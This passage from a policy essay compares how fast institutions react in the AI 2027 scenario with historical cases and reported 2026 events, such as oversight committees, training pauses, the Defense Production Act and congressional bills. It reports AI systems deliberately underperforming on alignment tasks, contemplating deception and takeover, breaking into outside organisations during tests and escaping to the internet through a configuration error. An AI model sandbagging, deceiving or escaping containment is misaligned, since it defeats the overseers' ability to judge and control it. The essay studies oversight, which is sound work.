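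In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee adopts a rule in November 2027 that gives every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, direct access to the logs of all interactions with the models. The members adopt it to stop one another from plotting with the AI, and it comes too late to help them judge Agent-4. Earlier access might not have helped much, since Agent-4 reasons in a form that humans can't read.

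### Deciding on weak evidence

No single piece of evidence against Agent-4 is conclusive. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the model had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's safety training would neither fix nor expose such a model. Sceptics inside the company reply that the probes often give false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm from a secure data centre.

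Waiting would produce better evidence, but the AIs would keep improving in the meantime. The chief executive's offer of more safety training appeals to a divided committee because members can accept it without settling who is right.

The Interim Committee also worked quickly. On 1 June 1945, 23 days after its first meeting and 37 days after Truman's briefing, it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, later changed his mind. In a memo of 27 June he argued for warning Japan first, but the recommendation stood. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

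This is a good precedent for the race ending, in which the committee lets a programme continue, but a poor one for the slowdown ending. The Manhattan Project had been working towards a usable weapon for about three years, and the committee's advice fitted what the project's leaders already planned to do. If the members had recommended against using the bomb, they would have had to persuade Truman and the army, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

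OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee took far longer. The board gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards, and OpenAI published the recommendations on 16 September 2024, 111 days after creating the committee. The board made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay the release of a model. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science, became its chair. This was a general review, not a response to an emergency, so the comparison makes the vote in *AI 2027* look more rushed than it is.

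OpenAI's response in July 2026 is closer to the story, although staff rather than a committee carried it out. Soon after the alarm on 19 July, they stopped the hacking tests that were running, and the next day they blocked the test altogether. By 25 July, six days after the alarm, the company had halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Four days later it found another version from the same family and shut that down too.

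By then the evidence was overwhelming and another company had suffered a break-in. OpenAI also lost little in sales by giving up the model, a research prototype it never intended to release. In the same kind of test on 27 June, OpenAI's staff had let the agents carry on, but the evidence was weaker then and there was no known victim. The evidence changed in those three weeks, while the time needed to hold a meeting did not. The Oversight Committee's evidence is more like that of June, so its vote to race is easier to believe than its vote to slow down.

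### Dismissing a chief executive

OpenAI's board had unusual formal power in 2023. It controlled the company through a nonprofit and could remove the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November it removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed. By the end of 20 November more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove him. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a mostly new board, and he formally resumed as chief executive on 29 November.

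The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed Altman's four-day dismissal for the new board, which published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024, 112 days after the dismissal began. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders.

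Acting quickly may have weakened the decision. The directors hadn't prepared the staff or the investors and gave the public few reasons, so they had hardly any allies when the employees rebelled. They had the legal power to dismiss the person at the top but no way to keep hundreds of engineers from leaving.

The staff protests in *AI 2027* have the same effect as the OpenAI letter but work sooner, because they prevent the dismissal of OpenBrain's chief executive.

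Their power is harder to explain, though. OpenAI's staff could have destroyed most of the company's value in 2023 by moving to Microsoft. When OpenBrain fires or sidelines employees over security in May 2027, Kokotajlo and his co-authors note that automation makes the loss "only somewhat costly". By October, AI systems do nearly all of the company's research and its human staff can barely follow it, so a threat to resign should worry the White House even less. The staff might still embarrass the government in public, or the president might fear losing the few people who understand the systems. Without a reason of that kind, the protests look like a repeat of 2023 at a company that no longer depends on its workers.

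### A letter with no threat in it

By 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face incident, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026). SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* later put the number above 1,300. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

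They neither asked any employer to stop work nor threatened to leave. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed it, so it was not really a revolt. Experts told Fortune the reasoning behind it was that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, and that only a neutral body could check whether everyone had slowed. OpenBrain's leaders use the same reasoning to keep going in September 2027.

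The 2023 letter made a specific demand of a few named people and threatened a penalty if they refused, and most of what it demanded was done in about a day, while the 2026 letter asked a government for a programme that would take years. OpenAI did slow down that August, but the break-in itself was a reason to do so, and there is no good way to tell whether the signatures mattered.

A smaller group of employees may have achieved more through ordinary channels. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI held back a new model in September because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. OpenBrain's safety team raises concerns in the same way, but they have no effect until the leak.

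### The pauses of 2026

OpenBrain's leaders refuse to pause for fear of DeepCent. Real companies faced strong competition in 2026 too, and they paused several times.

On 18 August, 28 days after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, described the suspension as part of a wider slowdown over security and alignment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

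On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April. The public learned of the oldest of these tests three to four months after it took place, a longer delay than OpenAI's. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

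OpenAI reacted faster the next time. On 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. By 25 September, the company had paused training of its most capable models, promising to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, about a week after it stopped. OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

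OpenAI set the condition for resuming training, judged when it had met that condition, and decided to restart. An oversight committee with real authority would have had to examine the fixes before training resumed, and a week is little time for outsiders to do that.

On 28 September OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is stronger evidence of restraint than the shutdown in July because customers would have paid for GPT-6.1 Astra.

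These decisions make OpenBrain's behavior in September 2027 look less realistic. Its managers hold meetings for weeks and stop nothing, while OpenAI's stopped training within five days of an escape that apparently did little damage. But OpenAI's pauses were short, and the company expected to carry on with much the same systems afterwards. OpenBrain's safety team asks for a bigger sacrifice than any of the companies made in 2026. It wants OpenBrain to shelve its best system indefinitely and go back to an older one while a rival catches up.

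### How the committee compares with history

The events of October 2027 can be at most 30 days apart, so the ratios below are upper limits.

| Step | *AI 2027* | Historical case | Story-to-history ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger to first meeting | At most 30 days | Interim Committee, 14 days | At most 2.1 |
| Trigger to main decision | At most 30 days | Interim Committee, 37 days | At most 0.8 |
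| Creation to main decision | At most 30 days | Safety and Security Committee, 111 days | At most 0.3 |
| Alarm or leak to shutdown of a system | At most 30 days | OpenAI in July 2026, 6 days | At most 5 |
| Decision against management | Holds | OpenAI's board in 2023, reversed after 4 days | None |

The committee forms at about the normal speed. In the race ending, it could form even more slowly than the Interim Committee did, because it only has to exist in time for a vote at the end of the month. It has to form earlier in the slowdown ending, because everything that follows the vote also has to happen in October.

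The story's committee decides faster than either historical committee, though only a little faster than the Interim Committee. That speed is believable for a vote to continue, but a vote to slow down on disputed evidence has no close precedent here. OpenAI's staff chose to carry on in the nearest equivalent situation, on 27 June 2026.

The slowdown ending's most optimistic assumption is that the company obeys. After the vote, the faction that wants to go faster remains strong, and the chief executive keeps his job and the support of his staff. OpenBrain still complies within weeks, and nobody resigns or goes to court. The Oversight Committee has the support of the White House and an angry public, while OpenAI's directors had almost no support in 2023, and their single failure is weak evidence about how the next attempt would go. But they failed despite having a clear legal right to act, and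 the Oversight Committee has only an amended contract.

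## Nationalisation and emergency powers

The amended contract that sets up the Oversight Committee is the mildest form of control the White House uses in *AI 2027*. Past American governments have gone much further, from telling a company which orders to fill first to taking over a whole industry. They usually issued these commands quickly, but getting companies to do something new took months.

### From contract terms to ownership

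A customer can add conditions to a contract within days if the supplier agrees. Kokotajlo and colleagues give OpenBrain's contract some extra force with a DX rating, the higher of the two priority levels for American defence orders. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before any others, so OpenBrain gets priority for equipment, but the rating doesn't let officials decide how the company runs its research.

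A company has to obey an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) even if it doesn't want the business. In a conservatorship, an official takes over the powers of the directors and shareholders, although the shareholders keep their shares. American regulators can do this to a failing bank, but no law lets them do it to an AI company. In a seizure, the government takes charge of a healthy company, normally in wartime, and returns it to its owners afterwards.

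Full government ownership is the slowest option, because the Constitution requires fair payment for private property, Congress has to approve the money, and a new public body has to hire staff. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took 69 days to pass a law moving airport screening from private contractors to a federal agency, which needed another year to take over.

Part-ownership can be much quicker, but it may bring little control. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, 15 days after President Donald Trump had called for its chief executive to resign. It paid mostly with grants it already owed the company. The chief executive stayed, and the government took no seat on the board.

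| Form of control | Legal authority | Usual time to the order | Usual time from order to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contract terms | Procurement law and the company's consent | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
| DPA order | Title I of the DPA | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
| Conservatorship | A law for the industry; AI has none | Days to weeks once the law exists | Days for new management |
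| Temporary seizure | A law, usually for wartime | Days to weeks once the law exists | Days for formal control, months for results |
| Full ownership | An act of Congress, or a purchase | Months | A year or more |

These times are rough, and they come from only a few cases.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for goods ranging from missiles to baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that the act has become a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

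The Defense Production Act originally gave the president seven kinds of power, including the power to requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The president can still put defence orders first, allocate scarce goods and pay companies to expand production.

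The best-established power lets the government make a company accept a contract and fill it ahead of its other work, so a cloud company might have to supply computing power to OpenBrain before its ordinary customers. OpenBrain might not need a new order from the president, because a company with a rated contract, meaning one given this priority, has to pass the rating on to its suppliers when it buys what it needs to do the work.

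The trailing AI companies have a better defence. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may refuse a rated order for something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A company could try this argument if it uses its data centres only to train and run its own models, but not if it also rents out spare capacity.

The power to allocate goods goes further. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government could use it to take up so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a leading model. This would be close to nationalisation without any change of ownership. She says the act, read literally, appears to allow this, but notes that the feasibility of doing so is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

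Presidents have hardly tested this power in recent decades. In April 2020 the government used it to hold back exports of masks and gloves, a much smaller step than making a company give its main research equipment to a competitor.

The DPA could plausibly let OpenBrain use capacity that other companies rent out, and perhaps data centres that rivals keep for themselves. But nothing in the act plainly authorises the forced sale in the slowdown ending. A judge might also think it significant that Congress once gave presidents the power to requisition property and then let it lapse. The rivals' consent therefore makes up for much of the missing legal authority.

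The act also keeps expiring, so a president who plans to use it in an emergency could find that most of it has lapsed, as happened in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an existing one, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, though they can arguably place new rated orders under some contracts that already have a rating.

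The Defense Production Act (DPA) was next due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend the act by five years. The bill would also limit any control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Trump invoked the DPA again on 22 October, so Congress had presumably renewed it in some form by then.

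Some members of Congress want to use the act to speed up AI. A November 2025 bill, summarised by BillTrack50 (2025), would treat important data centres and their power supplies as priority defence projects.

### How quickly past takeovers worked

| Case | Trigger | Order | Time to order | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Regulators tell Congress the lines must run as one system, 5 December 1917 | President Wilson takes control, 26 December | 21 days | Control from 28 December; congestion eases in spring |
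| Steel mills | Union calls a strike, 4 April 1952 | President Truman seizes the mills, 8 April | 4 days | Seizure averts the strike; Supreme Court rejects it on 2 June |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Treasury asks Congress for emergency powers, 13 July 2008 | Conservatorship, 6 September | 55 days | New chief executives within days |
| AIG | Agencies cut its credit rating, 15 September 2008 | Federal Reserve agrees to a loan in return for 79.9% of the company, 16 September | 1 day | New chief executive within days |
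| Ventilators | National emergency, 13 March 2020 | Trump's order to General Motors, 27 March | 14 days | First deliveries on 17 April, last by about the end of August |
| Atomic bomb | President Roosevelt receives Einstein's warning, 11 October 1939 | Roosevelt approves a faster programme, 9 October 1941 | 2 years | Army puts General Groves in charge, September 1942 |

Wilson could act within three weeks because Congress had already given the president the power, in August 1916, to take over transport in wartime. He decided to use it 264 days after the declaration of war in April 1917. Until then, the railway companies had tried to coordinate their trains through a voluntary board. The government left most of the existing managers in place and told them to run their lines as one national system. Traffic still got worse in January's snow before it improved.

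Truman acted faster, relying on the president's general powers under the Constitution rather than a statute. The DPA still allowed requisition in 1952, but his lawyers argued that the procedure was too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. A district judge ruled against him after three weeks. The Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three, 55 days after the seizure, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

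The steel case is a reason to doubt *AI 2027*'s view that the courts are too slow to matter. If a rival company had sued over the DPA order of November 2027, a similar timetable would have brought a first ruling in December and a final one in January. The president in the story would have a stronger case than Truman, because he could point to a statute, and judges might be reluctant to overrule him on national security. But even a temporary injunction would delay the transfer.

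The takeovers of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 met little resistance because both companies were close to collapse. They owned or guaranteed about half of America's mortgages, and investors were losing confidence in them. Congress had spent years debating a stronger regulator for them, so it could pass a law 17 days after the Treasury asked for help. The law protected directors from shareholders' lawsuits if they consented to a conservatorship, and both boards consented over a weekend. The conservatorships were still in force 17 years later.

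AIG, an insurance company, was about to run out of cash and could borrow only from the Federal Reserve, which demanded shares in return. AIG's largest shareholder later sued, and in 2015 a judge found that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers by demanding the shares. An appeals court threw out that finding in 2017. The rescue had ended years before either ruling, so neither could affect it. Since the rescue, Congress has barred the Federal Reserve from lending to a single failing company in this way, so the Federal Reserve couldn't take over an AI company as it did AIG.

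OpenBrain has no such weakness in October 2027, when it is the most successful company in its field. Real AI companies might be more vulnerable. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that cheap and free competitors could keep both companies from ever making a lasting profit. If investors gave up on them, the government could take over on terms closer to those of 2008. The trailing companies in *AI 2027* fall somewhere in between, because they can't match OpenBrain's products but own valuable data centres and don't face immediate bankruptcy.

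It also helps if officials can measure the emergency. In 1917 they could count the freight cars stuck outside ports, and in 2008 they could work out roughly when AIG's money would run out. In 1939 nobody could tell Roosevelt whether an atomic bomb was possible. His uranium committee met ten days after he received the warning, but the first experiments received only $6,000. The programme sped up after British scientists calculated in 1941 that a few kilograms of the right kind of uranium might be enough for a bomb. The army took charge the following year.

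The evidence against Agent-4 resembles the uranium research of 1939 in that it alarms specialists but is hard for anyone else to judge. Officials can more easily understand OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, which they can count in months. That may be why the Defense Production Act order in the slowdown ending is believable. The president issues it because OpenBrain has lost its lead, so he doesn't have to settle whether the AI was misaligned.

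Ventilators are the best case for judging how much an emergency order itself speeds up production. General Motors was already preparing to make them with a smaller company, Ventec, when Trump ordered it to. The first machines arrived three weeks later, but General Motors took about five months to deliver all 30,000, and by then hospitals needed far fewer. General Motors' own preparations probably explain more of the speed than the order does.

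The fuel order of October 2026 has the same problem. It lets the government offer financial incentives, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Experts told CBS News (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act*) not to expect any short-term benefit, because refineries take months to bring equipment back into service.

### Two-month security clearances

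Controlling a secret project also means deciding who may work on it. OpenBrain's staff have two months to obtain security clearances. This is close to the target in a 2004 law, which required American agencies to process 90% of applications in an average of 60 days.

Agencies have rarely granted clearances as quickly as they do in the story. In late 2024, the fastest 90% of top-secret clearances took about eight months on average, and secret ones took four to five. The story's timeline is therefore about a quarter as long as the real one for top-secret clearances and 40% to 50% as long for secret ones.

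*AI 2027* says officials expedite the security clearance applications. That is reasonable, because OpenBrain had about 3,000 employees in early 2026 and the government, which handles hundreds of thousands of cases a year, could process theirs first. It can also grant interim clearances within weeks while investigators finish their work.

Nationality is a bigger difficulty, because foreign citizens generally can't get an American security clearance and AI companies employ many of them. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses only "some non-Americans". Without many exemptions, it would lose more of its researchers than it does in the story.

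The outside specialists in the slowdown ending couldn't have received security clearances within October through ordinary procedures, but a determined official might override those procedures. In July 1943 General Groves ordered a clearance for the physicist Robert Oppenheimer over the objections of army security officers. Oppenheimer had already been running the Los Alamos laboratory for months.

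### What Washington did in 2026

The Trump administration began 2026 by trying to help AI companies move faster. In January its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that removing barriers to innovation was one of the three priorities of its AI plan, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Anthropic was the first company the administration tried to coerce, and the aim was to loosen restrictions on an AI model.

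Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon gave the company until the end of 27 February to allow unrestricted military use. According to ExoBrain (2026), a weekly newsletter, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to compel it under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Fortune's view that using the DPA would have been a "soft nationalization" of the company's production. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he sensed a fear of nationalisation behind many of the questions people asked him.

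Anthropic held out, and the Pentagon applied the label but didn't use the DPA. Anthropic sued on 9 March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 27 days after the deadline. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

This dispute is the closest real test of the contract that gives the White House leverage over OpenBrain. The government made its threat and carried out part of it within days, but the company didn't give in. OpenBrain has more reason to cooperate, because it wants the government's protection from China and regulation. But *AI 2027* assumes that a president who tightens a contract will want more safety, whereas the Pentagon wanted fewer limits in 2026.

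President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, in June. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It resembles the railways' voluntary board of 1917, which gave the companies a chance to solve the problem before the government took over.

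Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Clayton leads the group alongside officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Under its charter, the group is also meant to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

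By 16 October the Super Intelligence Force had started work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The next day Clayton said the force was considering making these reports mandatory. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Clayton saying that the government "immediately" told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems. If Anthropic complied, this was a small but effective response, though it came after the tests and didn't stop any AI work.

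The Justice Department now has its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. It created the task force in a memo dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The memo mainly concerns misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies that break the law.

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force 75 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. In *AI 2027*, the White House creates the Oversight Committee within 30 days of the leak, at most 40% of the time Trump took. The comparison is loose because later incidents may have influenced Trump more. He created the force less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosures in late September.

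The difference in powers is larger, because Clayton's group mostly makes recommendations and has no vote on which systems a company may use. If a president responded to the fictional leak of October 2027 by asking for a report in 120 days, he would receive it in late January 2028 at the earliest. By then, the time to make a decision in the race ending has probably passed.

### Centralisation in China

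*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicts more intervention by Beijing. In mid-2026 China's leader decides to nationalise AI research. The companies start by sharing ideas, and by the end of the year they are exchanging model weights and dividing work among their data centres. Within about a year the best researchers have joined a group led by DeepCent. The government builds them a secure zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends over 80% of the country's new AI chips there.

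There was no public sign of such a merger by the autumn of 2026. Chinese companies were still competing with one another, and Schneier on Security noted in August that Chinese and open-source developers were giving away models only a few months behind the best American ones. Releasing model weights serves part of the purpose of the story's merger, because Chinese rivals can use them too, but it doesn't pool the companies' chips.

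Beijing does intervene in the industry. In September 2025, regulators told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips. Companies could also cooperate secretly. The first stage in the story would be hard to see from outside, but dedicating most new chips to a single site would be much harder to hide.

Past cases suggest that the Chinese government, too, gives orders faster than it reorganises companies. In 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, ten days after its founder criticised them in a speech, but its restructuring continued into 2023. In 2015 the state merged the two main train manufacturers in about five months, but it already controlled both. A year is ambitious for merging private AI companies that compete for staff and customers, though not impossible if the leadership treats it as urgent. If the real process began in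 late 2026, it would run several months behind the story.

### Ordering control and exercising it

A president can order control about as fast as these stories require. In the slowdown ending, at most 60 days pass between OpenBrain losing its lead and the Defense Production Act order. In reality, the order for ventilators took 14 days and the mortgage companies' conservatorship took 55, so the fictional order took at most 4.3 times as long as the first and 1.1 times as long as the second. The fictional president may even be slow, since his staff drew up the plan in August. The events of 2026 raise more doubt about whether a president would want to give such an order than about how quickly he could.

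Exercising control is harder than taking it, and *AI 2027* makes it happen too fast. Railways, steel mills and mortgage companies came under federal control within days because the government asked most of their staff to keep doing their usual work. The race ending requires no more than that, because OpenBrain continues its research under official supervision. But the slowdown ending requires five companies to abandon their most important projects and give up the computers they run on, all in November.

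General Motors took about five months to fill its ventilator order, even though it was willing. Data centres should be easier to take over, because they already exist and a new user can connect to them remotely. But according to the scenario's footnotes, the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power, and OpenBrain could easily use only 50% of the world total. The rest is too scattered, too insecure or already used for essential work. Transferring the usable part would still involve new security checks and different kinds of hardware, and a single lawsuit could delay it by weeks. A transfer time of three to six months would fit the historical cases better than one month, and would put OpenBrain in full control of its rivals' computers between February and May 2028.

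## Legislatures, regulators and foreign governments

If a statute allows it, a president can order government control of a company within weeks. Legislators and foreign governments usually need others to agree before they can act. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the subpoenas and summits of October 2027 don't slow OpenBrain down.

How fast these institutions react depends heavily on what they are trying to produce. One committee chair can call a hearing, while a statute needs majorities in two chambers and normally the president's signature. For a treaty, governments that distrust one another must agree on what each may inspect.

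### Hearings and subpoenas

On 17 March 2018 the *New York Times* and the *Observer* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. Six days later a House committee formally asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to appear, and he testified in the Senate on 10 April, 24 days after the story. The *Guardian* had first written about the consultancy's use of Facebook data in December 2015, 28 months before the hearing, but Congress didn't call Zuckerberg then.

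The hearing did little by itself. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, fined Facebook $5 billion in July 2019 and imposed new privacy controls. Congress still hadn't passed a general privacy law by the end of 2025.

Something similar happened to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in late 2026. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported on its ties to Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate 35 days later, on 3 December. Before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to verify the location of their chips. The prospect of difficult questions at the hearing may have contributed to this decision, although the Commerce Department had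 also tightened its rules by then.

Congress reacted more slowly to the Hugging Face incident. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry by 11 September, 52 days after OpenAI admitted its part. The August recess probably explains some of the delay.

Whether Congress issues subpoenas depends largely on which party runs the committees, because members of the minority generally can't issue them. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) gives 3 January 2027 as the date when the subpoena power changes hands. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that somebody would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Kokotajlo and his co-authors published their story in 2025 and couldn't have known this. The president's opponents will control the real Congress in October 2027, so subpoenas within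 a month of a leak are easy to believe.

The administration officials who receive subpoenas in *AI 2027* could delay their answers by fighting the subpoenas in court. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he answered its questions in June 2021, after two years in court. Committees also compete with one another. Lau and colleagues recount that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some future committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

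### Emergency laws

Congress can legislate within weeks if its leaders agree to skip most of the usual steps. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The Justice Department had a draft ready in about a week, partly because it reused some proposals that Congress had previously rejected.

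Congress approved the 2008 bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The Treasury had asked for $700 billion in a three-page proposal, and the House voted down an expanded version on 29 September. Share prices plunged the same day, so members could see the effect of their vote, and they passed a revised bill on 3 October. The first banks received money 25 days later, when the Treasury bought shares in them. In November, the Treasury dropped its original plan to buy bad mortgage assets.

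The slowdown ending's payments to displaced workers are believable by this standard. In March 2020 Congress approved cheques for most American households two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency, and the first arrived about two weeks later. Such a law is easy to draft and leaves few people worse off.

A law against Agent-4 would be much harder to pass than the laws of 2001 and 2008, when the president asked for new powers and Congress granted them. The White House of October 2027 wants to run OpenBrain through its own contract and asks Congress for nothing. To stop the project against the president's wishes, legislators would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. The Democrats' large victory in 2026 gave them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

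### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's admission. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they drew it from a broader bill they had already drafted, so the two-day gap makes their response look faster than it was. They had released that draft on 4 June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the problem. The 269-page draft would have made the largest developers hire independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

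The bill stalled even after it had been drafted. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that as many as eight House committees could have claimed part of the original draft, so its sponsors broke it up. Eleven of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing there in November.

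The Senate can pass a bill without the usual debate only if no senator objects, and Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, had come out in favour of a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". Because of the midterm elections, he loses the chair in January, probably to the Democrat Frank Pallone (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). By 1 December, 133 days after OpenAI's admission, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. If the bill doesn't pass by 3 January, when this Congress ends, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

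The bill would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *AI Security and Loss of Control*, a digest of AI research and policy. That power could matter a great deal in a story like *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only in-house and a law that covered only products on sale would not apply to it.

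Anthropic circulated a weaker draft in October. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft would require independent evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal court to block the model, but only if it could foresee the model soon killing or badly injuring over 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. OpenBrain's researchers have only circumstantial evidence against Agent-4 and would struggle to prove that it posed such a threat. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

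### The moratorium of 2025

Congress can be much faster at dropping a proposal. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision barring states from regulating AI for ten years. In late June the Senate's adviser on procedure ruled that the provision could stay in the bill, and opposition to it grew, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

On Sunday 29 June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt rules on child safety and artists' likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis that night suggesting that the exemptions might not work. Campaigners got it to the Senate's leaders on Monday, while conservative activists reportedly called Blackburn's office. She abandoned the deal late that evening, about a day after agreeing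 to it. Cruz gave up too, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

The senators' task was easier because they only had to delete a passage from a bill they were already voting on. Their victory was incomplete. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft Obernolte and Trahan released the following June would have blocked some state laws for three years.

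Transformer doubts that the vote showed much concern about extreme risks from AI. Many opponents of the moratorium were worried about immediate harms, such as those to children, and a version that blocked only rules on extreme risks would probably have passed. The public in *AI 2027* is angry about jobs as well as misalignment, so a similarly mixed coalition could form. The coalition's quickest option might be to cut off money for OpenBrain's defence contract in a spending bill. That could backfire because the Oversight Committee exists only through that contract.

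### Regulators

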